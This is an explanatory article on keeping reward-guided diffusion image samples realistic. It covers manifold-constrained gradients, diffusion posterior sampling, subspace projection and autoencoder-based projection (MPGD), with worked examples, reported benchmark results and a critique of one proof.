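# Keeping reward-guided diffusion images realistic: manifold projection and adversarially robust classifiers

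## How reward guidance works and how it goes wrong

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Users normally steer it with a text prompt or a class label, which works because the training data paired pictures with prompts or labels. Reward guidance steers it towards something the training data never labelled. The user picks a second network, the reward model, which takes an image and returns a score. The score might be a classifier's confidence that the picture shows a goldfinch, the similarity that CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions) computes between the picture and a sentence, or a prediction of how much people will like the picture. At each denoising step, the sampling program works out which small change to the image would raise the score fastest and adds a little of it. Neither network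 needs retraining, so any ready-made image network with usable gradients can serve as a reward model.

The changes that guidance adds often build up into faint textures or colour patterns that no photograph contains but that raise the reward model's score. This is an example of reward hacking, which is any rise in the score without a rise in what its designers meant it to measure. Most remedies try to prevent it by keeping the guided image realistic.

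### Sampling and the guidance step

To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean image $x$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at step 0 to almost 0 at the last step $T$, so the picture fades as the noise grows. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. Dividing its prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the score, which here means the gradient of the log-density of noisy images and is unrelated to the reward model's score. This gradient points in the direction in which $x_t$ would become more probable fastest. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore treats denoising and score estimation as two descriptions of the same information.

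Subtracting the predicted noise and undoing the fading gives the clean-image estimate, the model's guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)$$

This is Tweedie's formula, an old result in statistics. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the estimate as the average over all plausible clean signals given the noisy one. Early in sampling, a great many pictures fit $x_t$, so their average is a blur. For example, averaging a dog facing left with a dog facing right gives a double exposure. The estimate is sharp late in sampling, when only one picture fits. At each step, the sampler takes the estimate, mixes it with slightly less noise than before, and repeats.

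For guidance, Bayes' rule says what to add. The score of images that meet some target equals the ordinary score plus the gradient of the log-probability of the target given $x_t$. The reward model ought to supply that second term, but its developers trained it on clean images and $x_t$ is noisy. One way round this, classifier guidance, is to train a special classifier on noisy images. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, took the other way and evaluated the target on the clean-image estimate. He, Murata and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, write the resulting update as

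$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - \rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t} L(\hat x_0)$$

where the loss $L$ is the negative reward and $\rho_t$ is the step size. One guided step then runs as follows.

1. The diffusion network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and the sampler forms $\hat x_0$.
2. The reward model scores $\hat x_0$.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss back through the reward model and then through the diffusion network, as far as $x_t$.
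4. The sampler takes its ordinary denoising step and subtracts $\rho_t$ times that gradient.

The exact term averages the exponentiated reward over every clean picture that fits $x_t$, whereas the update takes a shortcut and uses the reward of the average picture. Chung, Kim and colleagues bounded the difference for one family of problems, recovering an image from a measurement with Gaussian noise. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that the shortcut does not in general approximate the exact term, and they analyse guidance as plain gradient descent on the loss. That description seems more accurate when the reward model is a large neural network. Guidance is still usually said to target the reward-tilted distribution, which is the diffusion model's own distribution $p(x)$ reweighted by $\exp(\lambda \times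 \text{reward})$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

### Where real images lie

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Real images occupy a thin set, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it. Nobody has measured this set exactly, but *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a rough idea by counting the fixed directions that account for most of the variation in two standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. These counts are only a rough guide because they treat the data as flat, and the remaining few per cent of the variance includes real fine detail.

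Any small change to a real image is the sum of a tangent part, which stays on the manifold, and a normal part, which leaves it. Turning a bird's head, warming the light and lengthening the grass behind the bird are tangent changes, while overlaying a low-contrast checkerboard is a normal one. Projecting a change onto the tangent directions keeps the tangent part and deletes the normal part. On a curved manifold, this keeps the image on the manifold only if the change is small, because a long straight step along a tangent also leaves the surface.

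In *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, Chung, Sim and colleagues (2022) showed that if the image manifold is locally flat, nearly all noisy images lie in a thin shell around a copy of it, shrunk by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ to match the fading of the image. Suppose the manifold has $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ moves the image in all $d$ directions, but movement in the $k$ tangent directions doesn't change its distance from the shrunken manifold. The square of that distance is therefore a sum of $d-k$ independent squared Gaussians, which varies little relative to its mean because it has so many terms. Nearly all noisy images are thus about $\sigma\sqrt{d-k}$ from the shrunken manifold. With $d$ = 196,608 and, for illustration, $k$ = 1,000, that distance is about 442σ and typically varies by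 less than 1σ.

The denoiser was trained only on noisy images from that shell, so it has learned to denoise only there. Guidance is not restricted to the shell. He and colleagues argue that the update looks for a lower loss anywhere in the pixel space around $x_t$, so it may reach a point where the denoiser's output is unreliable. The next clean-image estimate is then worse, the reward model's next gradient is computed from that worse estimate, and the errors accumulate. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) traces visible texture and colour artifacts under strong guidance to this accumulation. He and colleagues also note that the earlier methods needed finely tuned step sizes, repeated re-noising, or a very large number of steps to avoid it.

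The shell result assumes that images are spread evenly over a flat manifold, which is not true of real photographs. Gaussian noise also gives every point some positive density, so the shell has no sharp edge and leaving it is a matter of degree. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) therefore defines the noisy manifold as the set of points whose density exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Why the reward gradient points off the manifold

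An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network's output changes a great deal. The standard way to make one is to repeatedly compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels and step along it. Reward guidance does nearly the same thing, except that the gradient also passes through the diffusion network and a denoising step comes between gradient steps.

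One possible reason such gradients point away from real images is that the training objective essentially does not constrain what a network does outside the set where its inputs lie. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) started from this hypothesis, and Melamed and colleagues proved a version of it for a two-layer network trained on data in a flat subspace. Each gradient-descent update adds some multiple of a training input to a first-layer weight vector. Training inputs have no component normal to the subspace, so the normal part of the weights keeps its random initial values. The network's gradient in normal directions is therefore left over from initialisation.

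With high probability, the length of the leftover is at least $\sqrt{ab/2}$, where $a$ is the fraction of hidden neurons that are active and $b$ is the fraction of input directions that are normal to the data. With half the neurons active and nearly all directions normal, this bound is about 0.5, while the length of the inputs grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when the normal directions far outnumber the hidden neurons, a small step in a normal direction flips the network's answer, and the same step does so for many inputs.

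Practical reward models are much deeper than the networks in the theorem, and their training images lie near a curved set rather than exactly on a flat one. The size of the effect also depends on training choices, since smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights made the theorem's networks more robust. So the theorem supports calling gradients normal to the manifold unconstrained, but does not show that they are always large. A better classifier trained in the ordinary way would not remove the problem. An ideal classifier compares how probable an image is under each class, and *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that these probabilities are all zero or undefined off the manifold. The network therefore has no correct answer to learn there unless its developers supply one, as adversarial training does by including perturbed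 images in the training set.

Shen and colleagues observed this effect in guided sampling. They used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images, to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", and plotted the classifier's loss at each step against its loss on 100 real photographs of the species. In a run that failed to produce the bird, the loss still fell to a low level. They also started from random backgrounds and followed the gradients of ResNet-50 and of a classifier trained on noisy images for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The classifier trained on noisy images produced something that looked like the target, while ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

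The denoiser partly corrects this, since it moves images back towards the manifold. But Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, observe that this pull is weakest at the start of sampling, when the image is nearly pure noise, and becomes dominant only near the end. Guidance has to act from the early steps to be effective, because they settle the layout of the picture.

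### A worked example

Suppose an image has two pixels and all real images lie on the horizontal axis. The horizontal direction is then tangent to the set of real images, and the vertical direction is normal to it. The reward model's gradient is (1, 3), so the score rises by 1 for each unit moved right and by 3 for each unit moved up. The vertical component is larger only because no training image constrained it.

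| Step | Gain in reward | Distance off the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit step along the gradient, (0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| Horizontal part of that step, (0.32, 0) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Unit step along the axis, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The gradient step gains 3.16 in reward but ends almost a full unit away from any real image. The best step of the same length that stays on the axis gains 1, so 2.16 of the 3.16, about two thirds, came from leaving the data. The vertical movement itself produced 2.85 of the 3.16, or nine tenths. This matches the measure that Srinivas and colleagues use, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold, which is 9 out of 10. A method that only deletes the normal part of the step keeps a gain of 0.32, whereas one that also restores the step to its full length keeps 1.

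The arithmetic doesn't show whether the reward given up in this way was worth anything. If the vertical gain of 2.85 reflected only random initial weights, deleting it lowers the reward score without making the image worse. If the reward model had learned something useful in that direction, deleting the gain would also reduce image quality.

Real images make the imbalance worse because they have far more normal directions than tangent ones. A 256×256 RGB image has 196,608 directions. If 1,000 of them were tangent and a gradient were spread evenly over all of them, the tangent part would hold about 0.5% of the gradient's squared length. The gradients of trained reward models surely have a larger tangent share than this, or guidance would never work.

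### Hacking with and without realism

The vertical movement in the example is off-manifold hacking because it raises the score while making the image unrealistic. On-manifold hacking happens along the horizontal axis. Suppose that moving right makes colours more vivid, within the range of ordinary photographs, and that the reward model scores vivid pictures higher because people in its training data tended to like them. A unit step to the right raises the score by 1 and the picture remains a plausible photograph, but a user who wanted a better composition doesn't get one. Projecting onto the axis does not change this step.

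*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of both kinds from image and video generators. Most come from models trained on a reward, whereas guidance leaves the model unchanged. High-frequency grid patterns and artificial textures are off-manifold. A video in which nothing moves, or output that has narrowed to a few high-scoring patterns, can consist entirely of realistic frames.

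The reward-tilted distribution multiplies $p(x)$ by a factor that depends on the reward. Off the manifold, $p(x)$ is zero or close to it, so no finite reward can make an unrealistic image likely. A sampler that matched the tilted distribution exactly would therefore hardly ever produce off-manifold hacking, which comes from errors in the learned score and from the clean-image shortcut. It would still produce on-manifold hacking, because the tilted distribution gives more probability to realistic images with undeservedly high rewards. A more accurate sampler would find these images more reliably.

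Lee and Lee make a related distinction between catastrophic failures, where the guided image collapses or distorts, and graceful ones, where it misses the target class but still looks like a real picture. They consider a model that fails gracefully more dependable, which is fair when a person can see that the image shows the wrong kind of bird. On-manifold hacking is harder to notice because the image is plausible and the score is high.

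Three measures of realism recur in the experiments. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated and real images by the mean and covariance of the features that a pretrained network extracts from them, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall among those of real images, which is roughly the share that look real. Recall is the share of real images whose features fall among those of generated images. It measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers, and it drops when guidance keeps producing the same few good pictures.

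None of the three was designed for guidance, and FID needs particular care. Lee and Lee point out that FID against all of ImageNet rises both when guidance damages the images and when it successfully narrows them to a single species. The share of images that a classifier labels as the target is even worse, because it counts off-manifold images that fool the classifier as successes. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers on guidance methods, and only two reported any measure that could distinguish successful guidance from these failures.

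## Manifold-constrained gradients in image restoration

In 2022, researchers in image restoration found that a diffusion model can itself remove much of the part of a gradient that is normal to the image manifold. Restoration starts from a measurement $y = Hx + n$, where $x$ is the lost original, $H$ is a known matrix and $n$ is noise. For inpainting, $H$ keeps only some of the pixels; for colourisation, it keeps only the brightness; and for computed tomography, it computes X-ray projections from a few angles. Many images fit the same measurement, and the diffusion model is used to favour the realistic ones. The loss $\|y-H\hat x_0\|^2$ plays the same role as the negative reward in guidance, so the two fields share most of their mathematics.

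### Overwriting the known pixels

The standard method at the time, Score-SDE, alternated ordinary denoising steps with corrections based on the measurements $y$. When the measurements were known pixels, the correction replaced those pixels with their measured values, noised to match the current step. For other measurements, it moved the image to a nearby point that fits $y$.

Overwriting the measured pixels ignores the pixels around them. Suppose real images have two pixels that always match, so the data manifold is the diagonal line. The current image is (0, 0), and the measurement gives 1 for the first pixel. Ignoring noise, overwriting produces (1, 0), which is 0.71 away from any real image. A perfect denoiser would return the nearest real image, (0.5, 0.5), and alternating between overwriting and denoising would converge to the right answer, (1, 1). A trained denoiser is less reliable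 because its training never included inputs like (1, 0).

Chung, Sim and colleagues saw this happen with photographs of faces, where a seam formed between the known and unknown regions during sampling and remained. The restorations also got worse as the number of steps rose from a few hundred to a thousand, so they concluded that smaller steps could not fix the method. RePaint, a rival method, reduced the problem, but it did so by alternating between noising and denoising many times at each step.

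### Differentiating through the denoiser

Chung, Sim and colleagues inserted a gradient step between the denoising and the overwriting:

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_{x_t}\|W(y-H\hat x_0)\|^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $W$ a weighting matrix, which is the identity for inpainting. They called this the manifold-constrained gradient (MCG). It depends on $x_t$ only through the clean-image estimate, so the chain rule gives, for any loss $L$,

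$$\nabla_{x_t} L(\hat x_0) = J^\top \nabla_{\hat x_0} L, \qquad J = \frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t}$$

The matrix $J$ is the denoiser's Jacobian, which records how the estimate changes when the noisy image changes. To find it, write the density of clean images given the noisy one with Bayes' rule, dropping the subscript of $\bar\alpha_t$:

$$p(x\mid x_t) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right)$$

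Expanding the square leaves one term that contains both $x$ and $x_t$, namely $\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}{1-\bar\alpha}\,x^\top x_t$ in the exponent. The estimate $\hat x_0$ is the mean of this density. Differentiating the mean with respect to $x_t$ brings down a factor of $x$ from the exponent, and differentiating the normalising constant subtracts the product of the means:

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}{1-\bar\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}[xx^\top\mid x_t]-\hat x_0\hat x_0^\top\Big) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}{1-\bar\alpha}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid x_t)$$

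So the Jacobian $J$ is a multiple of the posterior covariance, which measures how much the clean images that fit $x_t$ differ in each direction. If they don't differ in some direction, the covariance there is zero, and $J$ removes that component of the gradient.

The simplest case is Gaussian data with unit variance on a linear subspace. Let $P$ be the projector onto the subspace. Along it, the data contribute a precision (inverse variance) of 1 and the noisy image contributes $\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)$. These add up to $1/(1-\bar\alpha)$, so the posterior variance is $1-\bar\alpha$. In normal directions the variance is zero because every clean image lies in the subspace. Therefore

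$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid x_t)=(1-\bar\alpha)P, \qquad J=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,P$$

The projection removes the part of the gradient normal to the manifold and keeps the tangent part, scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$. In the two-pixel example, the loss alone would change only the first pixel, in the direction (1, 0). Projecting that direction onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5), so the known pixel also affects the unknown one, and the overwriting step that follows has to move the known pixel only half as far.

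Chung, Sim and colleagues proved the corresponding result for data spread uniformly over a locally flat manifold. Their proof omits the exact factor for this case, $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, but the step size absorbs it. They also noted that an ideal denoiser corrects an image only in directions normal to the manifold, so a gradient restricted to tangent directions complements it.

The Jacobian acts as a projection, up to a scale factor, only when the data have the same variance in every tangent direction. If the variance in some direction is $s^2$, the same calculation gives a multiplier of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,s^2/(\bar\alpha s^2+1-\bar\alpha)$. With $\bar\alpha=0.5$, this is 0.71 for a direction with $s=1$ and 0.014 for one with $s=0.1$. In the middle of sampling, the Jacobian therefore suppresses real fine detail, which has low variance, almost as much as it suppresses artefacts. Near the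 end, at $\bar\alpha=0.999$, the multiplier for $s=0.1$ is 0.91, so the detail is mostly preserved.

### The 2022 experiments

Chung, Sim and colleagues tested inpainting on 1,000 held-out images each from FFHQ, a set of face photographs, and ImageNet. All the diffusion methods used the same network and differed only in how they sampled. DDRM, one of the baselines, works separately on each singular direction of the measurement matrix, and LaMa is a network trained specifically for inpainting. The table gives FID for a missing 128 by 128 square and for 90 to 95% of pixels missing at random.

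| Method | Faces, square | Faces, random | ImageNet, square | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 23.7 | 21.4 | 25.4 | 34.8 |
| Score-SDE | 30.3 | 109.3 | 43.5 | 143.5 |
| RePaint | 25.7 | 38.1 | 26.1 | 59.3 |
| DDRM | 28.4 | 111.6 | 88.8 | 99.6 |
| LaMa | 27.7 | 188.7 | 26.8 | 134.1 |

Manifold-constrained gradients improve most on Score-SDE when the known pixels are scattered. This makes sense because each isolated pixel that the sampler overwrites has unknown neighbours that no longer match it. For a missing square, they improve only slightly on RePaint, and LaMa did better than they did on ImageNet with wide, irregular masks (20.4 against 21.9).

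The main measure for colourisation was LPIPS, which compares a deep network's features of the restored image with its features of the original (lower is closer). MCG scored 0.146 on faces and 0.160 on bedrooms, against 0.180 and 0.199 for Score-SDE.

The tomography test used 421 held-out scans and simulated a scanner that takes very few views. The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by about 3 decibels each time the squared error halves. With 18 views, MCG reached 33.57 decibels and the earlier diffusion method 29.85. With 30 views, they reached 36.09 and 31.97, so MCG did better with 18 views than the earlier method did with 30. Part of this gain may not come from the gradient, because Chung, Sim and colleagues also replaced the earlier method's projection step, which they found numerically unstable with little training data.

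The ablation is more informative about the gradient itself. It used the missing-square task on faces and measured the squared error on the known pixels as well as LPIPS.

| Variant | LPIPS | Error on known pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting only | 0.138 | 0 |
| Gradient at the noisy image | 0.271 | 12.99 |
| Gradient at the noisy image, with overwriting | 0.128 | 0 |
| Gradient through the clean-image estimate | 0.124 | 10.7 |
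| Gradient through the clean-image estimate, with overwriting | 0.089 | 0 |

Switching from the noisy image to the clean-image estimate cut LPIPS from 0.128 to 0.089. But the switch changed both the image on which the sampler evaluates the loss and whether the gradient passes through the Jacobian. The ablation has no variant that takes the gradient at $\hat x_0$ and skips the denoiser, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes. The projection argument plausibly explains the improvement, but this experiment did not isolate it.

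The extra backward pass roughly doubled the time per image, from 39 to 82 seconds. The method also failed when half of an ImageNet picture was missing, often filling the gap with an unrealistic mirror image of the other half. A network of the same design trained on faces did not do this. Chung, Sim and colleagues suspected that the ImageNet denoiser was less accurate because its training data are more varied. If so, the quality of the constraint depends on the accuracy of the denoiser.

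### Dropping the hard constraint

All these tests used noiseless measurements, for which matching the known pixels exactly is correct. With noisy measurements, an exact match copies the noise into the image and can amplify it. For example, if a blur reduces the contrast of a fine pattern to a hundredth of its original value, inverting the blur multiplies the noise in that pattern by a hundred.

Later in 2022, Chung, Kim and colleagues kept the gradient and dropped the overwriting, which gave diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). The ablation above suggests that this worsens results when measurements are exact, since the gradient alone scored 0.124, worse than the combination's 0.089. Without the overwriting, $H$ no longer has to be a matrix. It can be any differentiable function of the clean-image estimate, including a reward model, so the update for reward guidance is the DPS update with a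 different loss.

*Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (Zirvi, Tolooshams and Anandkumar, 2024) benchmarks both DPS and MCG. On faces, DPS had an LPIPS (lower is better) of 0.127 for filling in a missing square and 0.132 for removing motion blur, while MCG had 0.309 and 0.702. The two methods use the same gradient, so MCG's hard constraint most likely caused the gap. MCG's strong 2022 results seem to have depended on clean measurements.

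### Projecting onto a subspace of the current image

Zirvi and colleagues argue that MCG and DPS still push the sample off the manifold, particularly when the step is large. They object, among other things, that MCG projects onto the tangent space of the clean images while the update moves the noisy image. The two sets of tangent directions can differ when the manifold is curved. Projecting this way would not matter on a flat manifold, where a tangent step keeps the noisy image in its shell.

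Their remedy, DiffStateGrad, adds an explicit projection to existing solvers:

1. Treat the current noisy image, or its compressed code, as a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which breaks it into row and column patterns ordered by strength.
2. Keep the strongest patterns, enough to account for a chosen share of the variance.
3. Project the measurement gradient onto the patterns that remain, and take the step.

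They tested whether the choice of subspace matters by adding different projections to PSLD, a solver built on a latent diffusion model, which works on an autoencoder's compressed code and decodes it at the end. On restoring faces with 70% of the pixels missing, PSLD without projection had an LPIPS of 0.246. Projecting onto a random subspace made it worse, at 0.299, and projecting onto the gradient's own strongest patterns hardly changed it, at 0.242. Projecting onto the current image's patterns lowered it to 0.165. Low rank alone therefore does not explain the improvement.

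The method helps most when the step is large, as it is under strong guidance. With a large step on the same task, the projection cut PSLD's LPIPS from 0.463 to 0.165. On phase retrieval, which recovers an image from the magnitudes of its Fourier transform, it cut the share of failed restorations (PSNR below 20) from 26% to 4%. The gains elsewhere are smaller. DPS's LPIPS improved from 0.130 to 0.107 with random pixels missing and from 0.191 to 0.186 when enlarging images fourfold, while PSLD's got slightly worse at enlarging, from 0.313 to 0.320. All these figures come from samples of 100 images.

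Zirvi and colleagues prove that a projected step ends closer to the manifold than an unprojected one, but the proof assumes that the subspace closely approximates the tangent space. This assumption is in doubt because an image's strongest row and column patterns are not guaranteed to be the directions in which real images vary. Zirvi and colleagues also warn that the method reinforces the diffusion model's biases, and advise against it for problems such as imaging black holes.

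*Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) applies the hard constraint only along the singular directions of $H$ where the measurement is strong enough relative to its noise. In those directions the sampler inserts a suitably noised copy of the measurement, and elsewhere it relies on the diffusion model. The method had the best score on at least three of four metrics in most of the tasks tested. It doesn't carry over to reward guidance, because a neural reward model has no fixed singular directions.

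### Does DPS sample from the right distribution?

*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) disputes that DPS samples from the posterior, the distribution of images given the measurement. It compares the score implied by DPS with a true conditional score on 512 by 512 images and argues that DPS is closer to maximising the posterior, or looking for the single most probable image.

*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) examines small problems whose exact posterior is known. In some of them, DPS finds the right centre but underestimates the spread. In one, the posterior has several modes and DPS captures only the majority mode. In another, with an asymmetric set of possible images, it misses the true answer completely. Retuning the step size does not always help, and a larger spread can come with a skewed centre.

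If guided sampling behaves like maximisation, that may be tolerable in image restoration, where a user often wants one good picture. It matters more for rewards, because the sampler will favour images with extreme rewards more than the reward-tilted distribution does, and those images are the most likely to exploit a flaw in the reward model. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026) treats restoration and reward guidance as the same problem, with the reward-tilted distribution in place of the posterior. It derives an exact formula for the bias of DPS and analyses the numerical instability that appears when the constraint is very strict.

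### What carries over to a learned reward

The derivation above assumed a perfect denoiser and a flat manifold. A trained denoiser's Jacobian is only approximately a covariance. Training fits the network's outputs, not its derivatives, so the Jacobian need not be symmetric. Because there are so many normal directions, small errors in them add up. In the earlier example of a gradient spread evenly over an image with 1,000 tangent directions, the Jacobian multiplies tangent components by 0.71 when $\bar\alpha=0.5$. If it multiplies normal components by 0.01 instead of zero, they make up about 4% of the squared length of the result. If it multiplies them by 0.05, they make up about half.

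The flat-manifold assumption fails worst early in sampling. When $x_t$ is consistent with both a dog facing left and a dog facing right, the posterior covariance is large in the direction of the difference between the two pictures. A step in that direction changes the mix of the two pictures in the denoised estimate and isn't tangent to the image manifold. Chung, Sim and colleagues argue that their gradients are small at that stage, so errors there do little harm. Reward guidance can't rely on this because it has to act early.

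A measurement loss is also much harder to exploit than a reward model. For inpainting, the mismatch changes by at most as much as the image does, so a faint pattern can't produce a large gain. The loss also has a minimum, and an image that reaches it agrees with the known pixels, though the sampler may still have filled in the missing ones wrongly. A neural reward model has neither property, so the denoiser's Jacobian has to remove far more from its gradient. DPS still drifts off the manifold under strong classifier guidance. He et al. skip the denoiser's Jacobian and use an autoencoder for the projection.

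## Projecting guidance through an autoencoder

Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD), by He and colleagues, combines a shortcut that reduces the computation needed for guidance with a projection that should keep the image realistic. In their experiments, the shortcut made images slightly less realistic and the projection restored some of the lost realism.

### The shortcut

An ordinary guided step carries the gradient through the reward model and then through the diffusion network to $x_t$. MPGD forms and scores the clean-image estimate in the same way but then differs:

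1. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the reward model to $\hat x_0$ and no further.
2. The sampler moves the estimate: $\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 - c_t\nabla_{\hat x_0}L(\hat x_0)$, where $c_t$ is a step size.
3. The sampler mixes the moved estimate with the predicted noise, scaled for the next step: $x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$.

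Step 3 is DDIM, a standard sampler that can also replace part of the predicted noise with fresh noise. Skipping the diffusion network in step 1 saves both time and memory, because the computer no longer has to store that network's intermediate values.

The shortcut also drops the Jacobian that did the projection in image restoration. He and colleagues prove that their update and the DPS update are close if the noise prediction hardly changes when $x_t$ moves along the reward gradient. For Gaussian data on a flat subspace, the prediction changes by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ per unit of movement in a tangent direction and by $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ in a normal one. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.999$, near the end of sampling, these rates are 0.03 and 32. The two methods therefore handle the tangent part of the gradient alike, but DPS deletes the normal part and the shortcut keeps it, so the shortcut preserves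 the manifold only if something else has already made the gradient tangent.

### Three ways to use the autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network $E$, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder network $D$, which rebuilds the image from the code. Since the code has far fewer numbers than the image, a well-trained autoencoder has to use them to represent the ways real images vary. Three variants of MPGD use this property.

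MPGD-AE leaves the three steps as they are but changes what the reward model sees. It scores the reconstruction $D(E(\hat x_0))$, and the gradient runs back through the decoder and the encoder to the pixels of $\hat x_0$:

$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 - c_t\nabla_{\hat x_0}L\big(D(E(\hat x_0))\big)$$

A pattern that the autoencoder can't reproduce should then earn no reward.

MPGD-Z applies guidance to the autoencoder's code instead of the pixels. It encodes the estimate as $z=E(\hat x_0)$, updates the code by $z \leftarrow z-c_t\nabla_z L(D(z))$, and decodes the result. Real autoencoders lose some detail, so He and colleagues record the reconstruction error $\hat x_0-D(E(\hat x_0))$ before the update and add it back afterwards. This preserves fine detail, but also any artefact already in the estimate.

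MPGD-LDM is for latent diffusion models, which run the diffusion process on codes. The sampler estimates the clean code, decodes it into an image for the reward model to score, and moves the estimated code along the reward's gradient. It needs no encoder and no separate projection.

### Does the chain rule give a tangent gradient?

Write $J_E$ and $J_D$ for the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstructed image. For MPGD-AE, the chain rule gives

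$$\nabla_{\hat x_0}L\big(D(E(\hat x_0))\big)=J_E^\top J_D^\top g$$

Suppose the autoencoder is perfect, meaning that it reconstructs every real image exactly, every code decodes to a point on the manifold, and encoding a decoded image returns the original code. Each column of $J_D$ is the direction in which the decoded image moves when one number in the code changes. The decoded image stays on the manifold, so these columns span the tangent directions. Multiplying $g$ by $J_D^\top$ therefore removes the part of $g$ normal to the manifold. Multiplying the result by $J_E^\top$ maps it back to pixel space, where it is tangent only if the columns of $J_E^\top$ span the same directions as those of $J_D$.

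The proof by He and colleagues derives this from the fact that encoding undoes decoding, $E(D(z))=z$. Differentiating gives $J_E J_D=I$, from which they conclude that the two sets of directions are the same, but this doesn't follow. The two-pixel example, where real images lie on the horizontal axis and the reward gradient is $g=(1,3)$, provides a counterexample if the decoder is $D(z)=(z,0)$ and the encoder is $E(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5x_2$. This autoencoder meets all three conditions, since it reconstructs every point on the axis and returns every code unchanged. But $J_D^\top g$ is 1, and $J_E^\top$ turns it into $(1,5)$, so the projected gradient points further off the axis than the original.

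The conclusion holds if the encoder ignores movement in normal directions. More precisely, $J_E$ has to be the pseudoinverse of $J_D$, $(J_D^\top J_D)^{-1}J_D^\top$, and then $J_E^\top J_D^\top g$ is exactly the tangent part of $g$. He and colleagues describe their encoder and decoder as a pseudoinverse pair, but their argument uses only the weaker property, and ordinary training doesn't enforce the stronger one. An encoder trained only on real images is no more constrained to ignore normal directions than a reward model is, so MPGD-AE puts a second network with unconstrained gradients between the reward model and the image.

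In the example, moving the image up by one unit changes its code by 5, which moves the reconstruction 5 units along the axis. The score used by MPGD-AE therefore rises by 5 while the image moves off the data manifold. MPGD-Z avoids this problem because its step changes the image by $J_D J_D^\top g$, here (1, 0), which is tangent to the manifold for any encoder as long as codes decode to real images.

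### A flat manifold and an optimal denoiser

He and colleagues also prove that a tangent step keeps the noisy image in the shell where the denoiser was trained. The proof assumes that the manifold is flat and that the denoiser recovers the exact noise, and therefore the exact original image. No denoiser can do that early in sampling, when many images could have produced $x_t$. But on a flat manifold, the denoiser only needs to recover the noise in the normal directions. Clean images are zero in those directions, so any normal component of $x_t$ is noise, and an optimal denoiser predicts it exactly. A tangent step doesn't change this component, and step 3 scales it to the right size for the next shell.

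The assumption that the manifold is flat is harder to drop. A flat set that contains two photographs also contains their average, so under the theorem a double exposure lies on the manifold. The blurred estimates of early sampling lie off the real, curved manifold, where no tangent space is defined and the autoencoder has had no training. *DiffRGD* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that MPGD assumes local linearity and that its reliance on a perfect encoder makes it unstable.

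### Measuring the deviation

He and colleagues tested whether a real autoencoder keeps guidance on the manifold by comparing the direction of the guidance gradient with that of the diffusion model's score at each step. The score points towards more probable images, so if the inner product of the two directions is near zero, a small guidance step leaves the image about as probable as before.

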